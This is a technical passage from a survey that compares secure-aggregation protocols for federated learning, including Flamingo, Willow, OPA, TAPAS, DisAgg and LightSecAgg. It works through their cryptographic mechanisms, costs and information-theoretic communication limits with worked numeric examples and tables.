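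Flamingo also replaces the final rounds with all clients by two rounds with a committee of randomly chosen clients, called decryptors. They set up a public key whose secret half exists only as Shamir shares among them. A training round then works as follows:

1. A public random seed determines which clients take part and who is whose neighbour. Each client works out its own neighbours without exchanging any messages.
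2. Each client sends its masked update. It attaches its pairwise seeds, encrypted under the committee's public key, and an encrypted share of its self-mask seed for each decryptor. It can then leave.
3. The decryptors sign and compare a list of the clients whose updates arrived. They stop if too many are missing or if the masks no longer link the survivors together.
4. For each client on the list, the decryptors release their shares of the self-mask seed. For each missing client, they help the server to decrypt the pairwise seeds in its neighbours' messages.

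In the last step, each decryptor applies its share of the secret key to the encrypted seed, and the server combines the results. Nobody rebuilds the secret key, so the decryptors can use it again in the next round. The decryptors periodically pass their role to new, randomly chosen clients and change all the shares, so that old and new shares can't be combined.

The attachments are small. With 60 decryptors and about 40 neighbours, a client adds about 100 encrypted items of 64 bytes each, or 6.4 kilobytes in total, compared with a 64-kilobyte vector in Ma and colleagues' tests. A decryptor transfers slightly more than one extra update, and its work grows with the number of clients.

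Flamingo ran faster than SecAgg+ in tests because it spent less time waiting. The two protocols send about the same amount of data in total. Ma and colleagues ran both on a simulated network with 1,000 clients and waits of 5 or 10 seconds per step. Flamingo finished ten sums three times as fast, including its setup. With six 10-second waits, SecAgg+ needs at least a minute per sum, although its server computes for only about 1.4 seconds. Flamingo's server computes for longer but seldom waits for the slowest clients.

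The gain was larger in full training runs with 128 clients per round. On handwritten digit recognition, Flamingo took about 40 minutes to reach the same accuracy that SecAgg+ reached in about three and a half hours. On the CIFAR-100 images, Flamingo was 4.8 times as fast as SecAgg+. Flamingo took 1.4 times as long as unprotected training on the digits and 1.7 times as long on the images.

If anything, the comparison favoured SecAgg+, because Ma and colleagues let clients drop out while choosing neighbours. This made SecAgg+ much faster but may have weakened its security. However, the delays came from a simulator built for financial markets, with base delays of at most 53 milliseconds. The speed-up on real phones will depend on how long the server chooses to wait at each step, so the ratios are likely to differ from these.

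Flamingo is fast, but its assumptions are hard to meet on phones. It requires a key directory that covers every client, a trusted source of randomness, and a set of clients fixed before training starts. In its committee of decryptors, the fraction that is corrupt plus twice the fraction that may drop out must be less than one third.

The seed also picks each round's participants in advance, whether or not they are online. If only a tenth of clients were available at any moment, about 90% of those chosen would be missing. A server that accepted whichever clients were online would have to wait for the whole group before assigning neighbours, which would bring back the delay that Flamingo avoids. Ma and colleagues leave support for clients that join during training to future work.

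### Encrypted updates that add up

Willow drops pairwise masks altogether, so a client doesn't need to know who else is taking part. It encrypts its update with a key of its own by the earlier formula,

$$c_i = a k_i + p e_i + x_i \pmod q,$$

with the modulus $q$ now written out. A small example with ordinary numbers shows how the server decrypts the sum. Let $q = 1009$, $a = 523$ and $p = 64$, and let three clients hold 7, 12 and 5 as before. Each picks a small secret key and a small random error:

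| Client | Update | Key | Error | Encrypted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 108 |
| 2 | 12 | −1 | −2 | 370 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 757 |

The server adds up the encrypted values and gets $1235 \equiv 226$. Suppose it now learns that the keys add up to 4, but not what each one is. It computes $523 \times 4 = 2092 \equiv 74$ and subtracts this:

$$226 - 74 = 152 = 2 \times 64 + 24.$$

The 2 is the sum of the errors. The server discards it by taking the remainder after division by 64, which leaves 24, the correct sum of the updates.

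The server could try every key with numbers this small. In Willow's tested settings, $k_i$ is a polynomial with 2,048 to 16,384 coefficients. A long update takes many polynomials, and the client encrypts them with the same key but a different public $a$ for each. The key therefore stays short even when the update is long, and the committee handles only keys.

The server learns the sum of the keys as follows:

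1. Before any data arrives, each committee member creates a key pair and splits its secret key among the other members with Shamir's scheme. The server adds the members' public keys to get one public key for the whole committee.
2. Each client encrypts its own key $k_i$ under the committee's public key, using a second lattice scheme whose encrypted messages can also be added. It sends this with its encrypted update and a proof that it knows $k_i$, and then leaves.
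3. The server adds up the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys, as they come in.
4. When enough clients have contributed, the server sends the committee the encrypted sum of the keys. Each member applies its own secret key to it, adds noise to hide that key, and returns the result.
5. The server adds up the results to recover $\sum k_i$ and uses it to decrypt the sum of the updates. If a member has disappeared, the others send their shares of its secret key so that the server can fill the gap.

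Members first send their results encrypted, then release the keys in a second round. A corrupt member therefore has to decide, before anyone can see the sum, whether to sabotage it.

Bell-Clark and colleagues prove that the server can safely learn the sum of the keys if the keys and errors are slightly more spread out than the encryption would otherwise need. This needed proof because the sum might reveal something about each key. Their analysis allows small keys instead of uniformly random ones, which reduces communication by up to half.

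This version of Willow, for an honest-but-curious server, needs an honest majority on the committee, but any number of clients may be corrupt. A second server could replace the committee, as long as it doesn't collude with the first. In most two-server designs, both servers must process every update in full, but Willow's second server would handle only keys and could be much smaller.

### What Willow costs

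Bell-Clark and colleagues report that a Willow client uploads under 500 kilobytes for a vector of 100,000 entries, about 2.5 times the 200 kilobytes that the unprotected vector would take at 16 bits per entry. The upload grows with the number of clients because the encrypted values need room for the sum. The paper's encryption settings imply about 440 kilobytes for 1,000 clients, 570 for 100,000 and 680 for ten million, so the reported figure of under 500 kilobytes applies to the smaller groups.

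By the earlier formula, a SecAgg client would upload about 420 kilobytes for the same vector in a group of 1,000, and about 10 megabytes in a group of 100,000. A SecAgg+ client with 300 neighbours would upload only about 440 kilobytes in the larger group. Willow's messages are somewhat larger than those of SecAgg+, so its advantage is that clients don't wait for each other.

Bell-Clark and colleagues measured an upload of 38 megabytes for a vector of ten million entries. Elsewhere they write that both Willow and Flamingo need about 10 megabytes for such a vector, but that can't be right for 16-bit entries, which take 20 megabytes even without protection.

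Each committee member transfers about 124 kilobytes and needs less than 120 milliseconds to decrypt. These figures are the same for vectors of 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million entries. If clients encrypted their updates directly under the committee's key, each member would have to process a result as long as the whole update.

Most of the computation in Willow goes into proofs. A client takes up to 1.8 seconds to prove that it knows its key, though it can do this before it has an update to send. The server takes up to 407 milliseconds to check each proof, compared with about 2.5 milliseconds of total server time per client in Flamingo. Willow's server can check the proofs in parallel as clients arrive, so the checks need not delay the result much. For a million clients, the checks take about 113 hours of processor time, which Bell-Clark and colleagues estimate would cost under 50 US cents at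 the cheapest cloud rates.

Protecting against a malicious server requires another group of helpers, called verifiers. Without them, the server could send the committee one client's encrypted key instead of the sum, or count the same client many times. The verifiers check a tree of short commitments, in which each parent commits to the sum of its two children. The leaves represent the clients, and the root represents the total that the committee will decrypt. A verifier receives less than 1.5 kilobytes per client, however long the updates are, and several verifiers can divide up the tree.

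Verifiers can do less work by checking only random parts of the tree. If the honest verifiers together check 1.2 times as many leaves as there are clients, counting repeats, they have about a 70% chance of catching a server that cheats on one leaf. This makes sense only if the server has a lot to lose from getting caught, as a well-known company might.

### A committee that speaks only once

One-shot Private Aggregation, or OPA, reduces the committee's part to one message as well. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024), in *OPA*, base it on a pseudorandom generator $G$ for which adding seeds has nearly the same effect as adding masks:

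$$G(s_1 + s_2) \approx G(s_1) + G(s_2).$$

An ordinary generator can't do this, since changing its seed even slightly produces an unrelated mask.

Each client picks a random seed $s_i$ and sends the server its update plus $G(s_i)$. In the same message, it sends a Shamir share of $s_i$ for each committee member, encrypted so that the server can't read it. Each member adds up the shares it receives and returns the total. Because Shamir shares can be added, the server can rebuild $\sum s_i$ from enough of these totals. It then subtracts the mask $G(\sum s_i)$ from the sum of the masked updates.

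In one version of OPA, the generator multiplies the seed by a public random matrix and rounds the result down to a coarser scale, which causes small errors when outputs are added. For example, if rounding keeps only the tens digit, 37 becomes 3 and 48 becomes 4, which add up to 7, but their sum, 85, becomes 8. Clients leave room for these errors when they encode their updates, so the server can remove them at the end. The matrix lacks the ring structure of Willow's lattices, so this version does not depend on Ring-LWE.

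OPA sets the committee's threshold high enough that it needs no separate consistency check. With $m$ members, of whom $t$ are corrupt, the server must collect more than $(m + t)/2$ totals to rebuild the seed. Each honest member returns only one total per round, so the server can't get enough for two different sets of clients. SecAgg's signatures rely on the same counting argument. For a committee of 50, with 1% of the population corrupt and 1% of the committee dropping out, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou put the chance of drawing an unsafe committee at no more than 1 in 20,000.

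The papers count rounds differently, which can make the differences look larger than they are. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou give SecAgg eight rounds, which matches its four exchanges with each direction counted separately, while the single round they give OPA's clients leaves out the committee's. It is easier to compare how many messages each party has to send for one sum when the server may be malicious:

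| Protocol | Each contributing client | Each committee member |
|---|---|---|
| SecAgg | 5 | No committee |
| SecAgg+ | 6 | No committee |
| Flamingo | 1 | 2 |
| Willow | 1 | 3 |
| OPA | 1 | 1 |

Flamingo and Willow also need the committee to set up its keys beforehand. OPA doesn't, and its committee members don't need to store anything between rounds, so the server can use a new committee every round.

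In exchange, OPA's clients upload more data. With 20,000 clients, each uploads 2.36 megabytes for a vector of 50,000 entries, or about 47 bytes per entry, compared with about 5 in Willow's test with 100,000 entries. This comparison is rough because the tests differ in their numbers of clients and possibly in the size of the entries, but a nearly tenfold gap is still substantial. An OPA client's upload also grows with the committee because it sends a share to every member, whereas a Willow client encrypts its key only once.

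Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou compare OPA with LERNA, an earlier design in which each client first sends about 2 gigabytes of shares to a committee of over 16,000 members and then sends 0.91 megabytes per round. By their calculation, a client sends less data in total with LERNA than with OPA only after more than 1,300 rounds. Training may well last that long, but a given phone might take part in only a few of those rounds, so LERNA would hardly ever reduce the total data a phone sends.

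Reports of how much computation OPA requires seem to conflict. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou measured 0.31 seconds of server time for 1,000 clients, orders of magnitude less than the protocols they compared it with. Mehmood and colleagues, whose DisAgg protocol has a committee do the adding, say that OPA requires substantial computation from both server and clients. Willow's 407 milliseconds per client would come to almost seven minutes for 1,000 clients, but nearly all of that is for checking proofs of honest behaviour. OPA treats such proofs as an addition to the basic protocol, so the 0.31 seconds and the seven minutes cover different work.

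Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou also say that each committee member need only hear from about $\log n$ of the $n$ clients, or about ten out of 1,024. But if every client sends 50 shares, there are 51,200 shares to handle, and at ten per member that would take 5,120 members, five times the number of clients. With a single committee of 50, each member has to process a share from every client. This is still light work because the shares don't grow with the update.

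### Can Willow's committee stay in place?

Competitors often describe Willow as unsuited to training. *NFSA* (2026), a paper on a rival protocol, says Willow suits single counts over large populations but not repeated aggregation. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou say it is unclear how Willow could run for many rounds without repeating its setup.

Bell-Clark and colleagues, by contrast, name federated learning as an intended use and say that the committee can keep its keys for several sums. This works only for a limited time because the server rebuilds a member's secret key whenever that member drops out. If 5% of 100 members independently missed each round, then after 100 rounds, on average, fewer than one member would have been present every time. Once the server has every member's key, it can decrypt any client's update it has kept from those rounds.

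Willow's committee therefore has to make new keys now and then during a long training run. But the setup involves only the committee, perhaps 100 parties, and takes one or two rounds. Repeating it is inconvenient for phones and only slightly inconvenient for committee members that run servers, so it doesn't rule out using Willow for training.

### Tying each message to its sender

A client that never communicates with the other clients can't tell whether they exist. In basic OPA, a malicious server can replace every client's shares except the victim's with encrypted zeros. The committee then adds up the shares as usual, which lets the server rebuild the victim's seed. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou describe this attack themselves and recommend that every client sign its messages, which again requires a key directory for all clients.

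*TACITA* (Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues, 2025) builds such signatures into the protocol from the start. Clients sign their encrypted updates, and the server combines the signatures into one short signature on the sum. The committee can use it to check that the server added up signed contributions. The sizes of the combined signature and of each client's message don't depend on the number of clients. Clients can also encrypt their updates for a committee without a new setup for each sum.

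Madathil and colleagues say that Willow and OPA let the server manipulate the sum, and so achieve differential privacy "at best", while TACITA achieves full privacy. This compares a protocol that has a directory with two that are meant to work without one. Adding signatures to OPA would also stop the server from inventing shares in a client's name. In Willow, the verifiers prevent the server from counting a client twice, but the server can still add fake contributors because contributors don't have to register.

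TACITA improves on OPA with signatures by keeping the evidence short, but its directory is as open to fake registrations as SecAgg's. For hospitals that know each other, a directory is easy to provide and TACITA's guarantee is clearly better. For millions of phones, the choice depends on whether someone can run a directory that keeps fake devices out.

### Lighter work for the committee

Two protocols from 2026 reduce the committee's work while leaving the clients' part largely unchanged. *Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) uses batched threshold encryption, which lets a committee decrypt a batch of messages by releasing one short value. Each committee member's work and traffic therefore stay constant regardless of the number of clients or the length of their updates. Like OPA and TACITA, Lighthouse takes one round for the clients and one for the committee.

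With 1,024 clients, Lighthouse reduces traffic from the server to the committee by more than 100 times compared with Flamingo and Willow, and traffic from the committee to the server by more than 300 times. However, committee traffic is a small part of the total. In Willow, 1,024 clients with 100,000 entries each would together upload about 506 megabytes, while a committee of 100 without separate verifiers would transfer about 12 megabytes. Removing all of the committee's traffic would therefore save little more than 2%.

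The saving matters more to the committee members, especially if they are phones that serve in many rounds. In exchange, Lighthouse is less flexible, because its basic protocol works with a fixed set of clients. Garg and colleagues offer an extension for clients that come and go, which is equally efficient for those clients, whereas Willow was designed for such clients from the beginning.

In Willow, the verifiers' work grows in proportion to the number of clients. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work. As contributions arrive, the server keeps updating one short proof that it has added everything correctly so far, and the committee checks only the final proof. With 8 million clients, the proof is less than 60 kilobytes and takes less than a second to check.

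Hafezi and colleagues describe this as a 100,000-fold improvement over Willow. The figure is plausible for the amount of data checked, since 8 million clients at 1.5 kilobytes each make 12 gigabytes. It compares the verifiers' total work, which Willow can split among many verifiers, and excludes the work of producing the proof, which the server does. The clients' uploads don't get smaller. With a thousand clients, Willow's verifiers would have only about 1.5 megabytes to check.

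WillowFold also repairs a gap in Willow's security proof. Willow's clients prove that they know their own keys, to stop an attacker from cancelling out every key but a victim's. The original security argument required too little of these proofs. Hafezi and colleagues show that forging one must remain infeasible even for an attacker who has seen many valid proofs from others. Willow's server collects a valid proof from every client, so any implementation needs a proof system that meets this stronger requirement.

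## What does it cost to secret-share the update or its mask directly?

A client that gives every peer a full-length share of its update multiplies its upload by the number of peers. Sharing with fewer parties, or packing the update so that each share is shorter, can reduce the upload to between one and about ten times the size of the plain update. In return, the server no longer has to regenerate thousands of masks when clients drop out.

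SecAgg clients share only short keys, because a Shamir share is as long as the secret. Sharing the update itself would be simpler, since there would be no masks to remove. Each client would add up the shares it holds, and the server could rebuild the sum of the updates from any $t$ of these totals. But with 100 clients and a 4-megabyte update, each client would send 396 megabytes of shares and then a 4-megabyte total.

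### Two servers instead of many peers

If two servers can be trusted not to collude, each client needs only two shares. The client adds a random mask to its update, sends the result to the first server, and sends the mask to the second. It can generate the mask from a 32-byte seed and send the seed instead of the full mask.

The three clients from the earlier example have inputs 7, 12 and 5, here with masks 50, 9 and 17 modulo 64. The first server receives the masked inputs 57, 21 and 22, which add up to 100, or 36 modulo 64. The second server expands the seeds, adds up the masks to get 76, or 12 modulo 64, and sends only this total to the first server. The first server subtracts it and gets $36 - 12 = 24$, the sum of the inputs.

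With 1,024 clients, a million parameters and 16-bit values, the expansion factor is 1.63, compared with 1.73 for SecAgg. Each masked value still needs its ten spare bits, but clients no longer send the keys and shares that SecAgg requires. A client that drops out causes no extra work, because both servers leave it out.

The first server receives 3.5 gigabytes of masked updates. The second receives 33 kilobytes of seeds but has to expand them into 1,024 masks with a million entries each, which would take about 21 seconds at the speed of the 2017 SecAgg prototype. A SecAgg server would need about 33 minutes to regenerate its masks if 10% of the same clients dropped out.

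The second server must also set a minimum number of clients for each total of masks it releases, and release only one total per round. Otherwise, the first server could obtain a single client's mask and read that client's update. If the two servers pool what they have, they can read every update, even if all the clients are honest. If either server fails, the round fails, because no one else holds its half of the data.

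### TAPAS and the lighter second server

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2026), in *TAPAS*, remove the need for the second server to expand the seeds. Like Willow and OPA, their protocol uses masks that can be added by adding the short secrets behind them. Client $i$ sends the first server

$$y_i = A s_i + e_i + \Delta x_i \pmod q,$$

where $A$ is a public random matrix with one row per parameter, $s_i$ is a short secret vector, $e_i$ is a vector of small errors and $\Delta$ is a scaling factor. The client sends $s_i$ to the second server, which adds up the secrets and passes on the total. The first server subtracts $A \sum s_i$ from the sum of the $y_i$, divides by $\Delta$ and rounds. If $\Delta$ is 15, the updates add up to 24 and the errors to 2, it is left with $15 \times 24 + 2 = 362$, and $362/15$ rounds to 24.

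In this basic version, the second server's traffic and work depend on the number of clients, not the size of the model. The upload is somewhat larger than with an ordinary seed because each value needs extra bits to hold the errors. With 1,024 clients and 16-bit values, perhaps ten more bits per value would make the upload a little over twice the plain size. The matrix has no ring structure, so the quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 does not apply.

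Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou timed a stronger version, which protects against a malicious server and makes clients prove that their values are within a permitted range. They compared it with two older systems, Prio and Elsa, in which both servers process every full-length vector. These are the times for 100 clients with 262,144 values each:

| System | Each client (s) | First server (s) | Second server (s) |
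|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | 73.4 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| Elsa | 13.8 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| TAPAS | 0.8 | 10.2 | 0.5 |

The advertised 93-fold speedup over Prio is the client's. The first server is only about 1.5 times as fast as in either older system.

The second server's time is short but grows with the length of the vector, rising from 0.16 seconds to 0.28 and then 0.52 as the length doubled twice. This growth is expected because, in this version, the second server has to expand a seed for each client into an extra full-length mask and check it against a commitment. If the growth stayed linear, the second server would take about three minutes for 100 clients with 100 million parameters each.

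The tests ran on one 36-core cloud machine and measured only computation, not communication, which may be the largest overhead. Each challenge in the clients' proofs has three possible values, so a cheating client can pass one repetition about a third of the time. Reducing that chance to $2^{-128}$ takes 81 repetitions, each with a response at least as long as the update. The proofs alone would be more than 80 times the size of the plain update. Another version has much shorter proofs and keeps the upload close in size to that of the basic protocol, but its computations are slower and its proofs rely on cryptography that a quantum computer could break.

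The timings may also be too low. The paper uses one symbol for both the security level, set at 128 in the tests, and the length of the secret vector. OPA uses a secret of 2,048 numbers for about the same security level. If the TAPAS tests used secrets of only 128 numbers, a secure version would be slower.

### Who could run the second server

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou suggest that a laptop or a t3.micro, one of Amazon's smallest rented machines, would be enough for the second server. A t3.micro costs about a cent an hour, so a university, an auditor or a non-profit could afford the hardware, though keeping the machine secure and available would cost far more. Cheap hardware helps with trust because it widens the choice of independent operators. Separate operators are not enough if both servers run at the same cloud company, because that company may be able to see both halves of every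 update.

TAPAS also lets the servers identify who caused a failed round. Clients sign their messages, and before the servers exchange any client data, both sign a list of the clients they have heard from. If a check later fails for one of these clients, the servers exchange the signed messages that client sent them. If the two messages contradict each other, the client is at fault. If they are consistent, the server that reported the failure is at fault.

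As described, this procedure would let a malicious first server read an honest client's update. The server could raise a false alarm about the client and receive the client's secret, and the two messages together reveal the update. The server would be caught only after it had read the update.

### Packing many values into one share

Without a trustworthy second server, clients can still avoid full-length shares by hiding several values in one polynomial. Suppose a client wants to share the numbers $u$ and $v$. It picks a random number $r$ and gives person $i$ the value at $x = i$ of

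$$f(x) = u + vx + rx^2,$$

with arithmetic modulo a prime. Any three shares determine $u$, $v$ and $r$, and any one share reveals nothing because $r$ is random. Each share is a single number but covers two values, so a long vector needs shares only half as long.

A polynomial can carry $\rho$ values and enough random numbers to hide them from $c$ colluders. Each share is then $1/\rho$ as long as the vector, but rebuilding the vector takes $\rho + c$ shares. Packing more values into each polynomial therefore makes the shares shorter but allows fewer of them to be missing.

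FastSecAgg, a 2020 protocol, used a form of packing to share whole updates among clients. It made the computation much faster, but Mehmood and colleagues note that it tolerates fewer dropouts and gives weaker privacy than SecAgg. Their protocol, DisAgg, sends packed shares to a committee instead of to every client.

### A committee that does the adding

In Willow and OPA, the committee handles only short keys. In DisAgg, its members, called aggregators, add up shares of the updates themselves:

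1. Clients send the server their public keys. The server picks some of these clients at random as aggregators and passes the keys between the aggregators and everyone else.
2. Each of the other clients trains the model, packs its update and splits it into one share per aggregator. It encrypts the shares, sends them to the server and can then leave.
3. The server forwards the shares. Each aggregator decrypts the ones it receives, adds them up and returns the total.
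4. The server rebuilds the sum of the updates from enough of these totals.

A client sends $A/\rho$ times as many numbers as its update contains, where $A$ is the number of aggregators and $\rho$ is the number of values packed into each share. In one test with 10,000 clients and 10,000 parameters, each client packed 100 values into each share and sent shares to 220 aggregators, so it sent 2.2 times as many numbers as its update contained. At 128 bits per number, the shares totaled 352 kilobytes, almost nine times the size of an unshared update with 32-bit values.

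Much of this traffic is avoidable. Shamir's scheme hides secrets perfectly even with a modulus as small as 31, so security doesn't require the 128-bit numbers that Mehmood and colleagues describe as consistent with its requirements. The modulus only has to be large enough to hold the sum and give each share a different point. They suggest packing two parameters into each 128-bit number, which would halve the traffic.

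The aggregators have the heaviest load. In the same test, each downloaded about 16 megabytes to help add up updates of 40 kilobytes. With 551 aggregators, the download fell to 5.2 megabytes, but DisAgg's speedup over OPA also fell, from 3x to 1.18x.

The largest direct comparison with OPA used 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters. Mehmood and colleagues simulated all the parties on a single machine with server processors. They timed the computation, but calculated the communication times from the amounts of data and assumed connection speeds. They also tried several packing levels for each protocol and kept the fastest:

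| Stage | OPA (s) | DisAgg (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 51.0 | 14.0 |
| Client communication | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| Committee communication | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Client computation | 27.8 | 6.2 |
| Committee computation | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| Server computation | 211.2 | 8.9 |
| Total | 298.3 | 65.3 |

DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast overall, mainly because its server had so little to compute. Server computation is also the easiest part to speed up by buying more hardware. If both protocols had servers ten times as fast, DisAgg's advantage would shrink to about 1.9 times, and it would still use more of the phones' bandwidth.

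The 3.7 seconds for committee communication looks too low. With 830 aggregators, a share must pack fewer than 830 values, so each aggregator must download at least 193 megabytes of 128-bit numbers. At the 20 megabytes per second that the paper assumes for 5G phones, this takes nearly ten seconds, but DisAgg would still clearly be the faster protocol.

The claim of a 25-fold speedup with a million clients and a million parameters is weaker, because it was calculated from formulas rather than measured. Each aggregator would have to download over 12 gigabytes per round. The settings are also inconsistent. Each share packs 1,331 values, so more than 1,331 of the 1,607 aggregators would have to respond, but the assumed dropout rate of 20% would leave only about 1,286. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that the download could fall to 269 megabytes with DisAgg still three times as fast as OPA. By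 their formula, however, each share would then have to pack about 59,000 values, which would require at least that many aggregators.

DisAgg also needs fast connections to outperform OPA. It was 10–30% faster when 40% of the clients had 4G connections and the rest had 5G, but 20–30% slower when that 40% had 3G instead.

The protocol's overhead matters less for models that take a long time to train. In a test with DistilBERT, a small language model with 297,000 trainable parameters, a round took 76 seconds with DisAgg, 74 without protection and 362 with OPA. The 3% overhead is within the noise, since the DisAgg clients had more to compute than the unprotected clients but finished seven seconds faster. In an image-classification test, DisAgg's overhead was 20%.

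DisAgg assumes an honest-but-curious server that picks the aggregators at random. If the server might cheat in this choice, the protocol needs a trusted source of randomness. It also assumes limits on the fractions of clients that collude and that drop out, and chooses the committee size so that the chance of too many colluders is below $2^{-40}$ per round.

Mehmood and colleagues describe the privacy as information-theoretic, meaning no amount of computing power could break it. This is true of the shares but not of the whole protocol, because the shares pass through the server under Diffie–Hellman encryption, as in SecAgg.

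### Sharing the mask in advance

A client can also share its mask instead of its update. Masks do not depend on the training data, so clients can exchange the shares before or during training, when nobody is waiting for them. *LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2021) uses packed shares so that the server can recover the total mask of all surviving clients in one step.

Suppose there are $N$ clients, at most $T$ of them collude, and at least $U$ remain to the end. Each client picks a random mask as long as its update, which has $d$ numbers. It packs $U - T$ values of the mask into each polynomial, so the piece for each other client has

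$$\frac{d}{U - T}$$

numbers. The client later uploads its update plus its mask. The server announces whose updates arrived, and each survivor adds up its pieces of those clients' masks and returns the total. Any $U$ of these totals are enough to rebuild the total mask.

For example, take four clients with two-number updates, of whom one may collude and one may drop out. Then $N = 4$, $T = 1$ and $U = 3$, so each piece is a single number. The clients use the polynomial $u + vx + rx^2$ modulo 31, with the mask $(u, v)$. Client 4 drops out before sending its masked update, so its mask does not matter. The others have these values:

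| Client | Update | Mask | Random $r$ | Masked update | Piece for client 1 | Piece for client 2 | Piece for client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 2) | (3, 5) | 1 | (10, 7) | 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | (12, 3) | (10, 2) | 4 | (22, 5) | 16 | 30 | 21 |
| 3 | (5, 4) | (6, 9) | 2 | (11, 13) | 17 | 1 | 20 |

Each survivor adds up its column and sends the result, so the server receives 11, 17 and 6 (modulo 31). Only one polynomial of this form passes through these three values,

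$$19 + 16x + 7x^2,$$

so the total mask is $(19, 16)$. The masked updates add up to $(12, 25)$. Subtracting the total mask leaves $(-7, 9)$, or $(24, 9)$ modulo 31, which is the correct sum.

During recovery, each survivor sent one number half as long as its update, and the server rebuilt one mask. Under SecAgg, the server would have had to generate three self-masks and the three pairwise masks left uncancelled when client 4 dropped out. But each client first had to send three pieces totaling 1.5 times the length of its update.

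Larger groups shift more of the communication to the beginning. The image classifier that So and colleagues trained has 1.2 million parameters, so an update takes 4.8 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter. With 200 clients, 100 possible colluders and at least 140 survivors, each piece is one fortieth of the update. A survivor sends 121 kilobytes at recovery, but each client uploads 24 megabytes of pieces beforehand. SecAgg's keys and shares for a group this size take about 45 kilobytes per client.

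If half of the 200 clients may collude and nearly half may drop out, $U$ must be 101. Each piece is then as long as the update, and every client has to send 960 megabytes in advance, the same amount as in ordinary full-length sharing.

So and colleagues ran the protocols on small cloud machines with 320-megabit connections. With 10% dropouts, a round took 145 seconds with LightSecAgg, 471 with SecAgg+ and 1,048 with SecAgg. Most of the difference between LightSecAgg and SecAgg came from recovery, which took 41 seconds with LightSecAgg and 911 with SecAgg. With 50% dropouts, a LightSecAgg round took 300 seconds, partly because exchanging the pieces took nearly three times as long.

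But the SecAgg software in this comparison was slow. At the 2017 prototype's speed, generating the 3,780 masks would take about 91 seconds. SecAgg would then finish a round in about 227 seconds, only 1.6 times as long as LightSecAgg. LightSecAgg's speedup in a real system therefore depends heavily on how quickly the server generates masks.

LightSecAgg also lets the server add up updates that clients started in different training rounds, because clients choose their masks independently. Doing this with pairwise masks would require clients to know in advance whose updates the server will combine.

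It protects only against an honest-but-curious server, though. A malicious server that got the total mask for clients 1, 2 and 3 and then the total for clients 1 and 2 could subtract one from the other to get client 3's mask, then use it to read client 3's update.

### The least possible traffic

Zhao and Sun (2021), in *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, worked out how little data clients can send if privacy has to hold against unlimited computing power. For every number in the update, each client must send at least one number in its first message and at least

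$$\frac{1}{U - T}$$

numbers at recovery. If $U \le T$, secure aggregation is impossible.

The first limit holds because, if all the other updates were zero, the sum would equal this client's update, so its message has to be at least as long as the update. For the second, suppose that exactly $U$ clients reply at recovery and $T$ of them collude with the server. The server could already work out the colluders' replies, so the other $U - T$ replies together have to supply all the missing information about the total mask, which is a whole vector.

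LightSecAgg meets both limits exactly, but the limits exclude the cost of distributing the keys or mask pieces, because Zhao and Sun assume a trusted third party has handed them out. In the example with 200 clients, the limits cover the 4.8-megabyte masked update and the 121 kilobytes at recovery, but not the 24 megabytes of mask pieces.

The limits don't apply to SecAgg either, because its masks come from short seeds and are secure only against attackers with limited computing power. Giving up perfect secrecy lets a SecAgg client in the same group send about 6 kilobytes at recovery, far less than the 121 kilobytes the limits would otherwise require.

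*Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding limits for clients that broadcast to each other without a server. The first message must still be at least as long as the update, and the minimum at recovery rises to $1/(U - T - 1)$ of an update. With 140 survivors and 100 colluders, this is 1/39 instead of 1/40, so removing the server adds very little to each message. These limits also exclude key distribution.

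### SwiftAgg+ and the server's share

Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and colleagues (2022), in *SwiftAgg+*, avoid a separate distribution of masks by sharing the packed updates themselves. With $D$ dropouts, a client packs $N - T - D$ values into each share and sends one share to every other client. Each client adds up the shares it holds and sends the total to the server. Measured in lengths of one update, the traffic is

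$$\text{server receives } 1 + \frac{T}{N - T - D}, \qquad \text{each client sends at most } 1 + \frac{T + D}{N - T - D}.$$

Neither figure can be less than 1. With 100 clients, 5 colluders and 5 dropouts, the server receives 1.06 times the size of one update and each client sends 1.11 times, both close to the minimum. With 200 clients, 100 colluders and 60 dropouts, the server receives 3.5 times the size of one update and each client sends 5 times. SwiftAgg+ is therefore nearly optimal only when colluders and dropouts are a small fraction of the clients.

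This greatly reduces the server's traffic, since in most protocols the server receives a masked update from every client. However, the reduction depends on clients sending data directly to each other. If phones have to send their shares through the server, it still handles all that traffic.

SwiftAgg+ can also work with fewer connections by arranging clients in small groups that pass their totals along a tree. For the 100 clients with 5 colluders and 5 dropouts, groups of 11 (the last one not full) reduce the number of connections from about 5,050 to 600. In exchange, the server receives 6 updates' worth of data and each client sends up to 11.

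### Counting the keys as well

*Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wan and Caire, 2026) includes the cost that the earlier limits left out. Its protocol works however many clients drop out before sending their updates, without fixing the number of survivors in advance, and tolerates up to $N - T - 1$ missing clients at recovery. If $S$ clients are missing at that stage, each of the others sends a message $1/(N - T - S)$ the size of an update, so messages are shorter when more clients remain.

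To make this possible, each client has to send every other client key material as large as its whole update. Zhu and colleagues prove that any protocol with the same flexibility and perfect secrecy needs more than half this total. With 200 clients, 100 colluders and the 4.8-megabyte model, their protocol needs 960 megabytes per client before clients send their updates, and any other such protocol would need at least 485 on average.

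LightSecAgg can send less because it gives up this flexibility. The table compares each client's upload when 60 of the 200 clients drop out, in multiples of the update's length. It excludes short keys and spare bits:

| Method | Before the update | With the update | At recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length Shamir shares | 0 | 199 | 1 | 200 |
| Protocol of Zhu and colleagues | 199 | 1 | 0.025 | 200 |
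| LightSecAgg | 4.98 | 1 | 0.025 | 6 |
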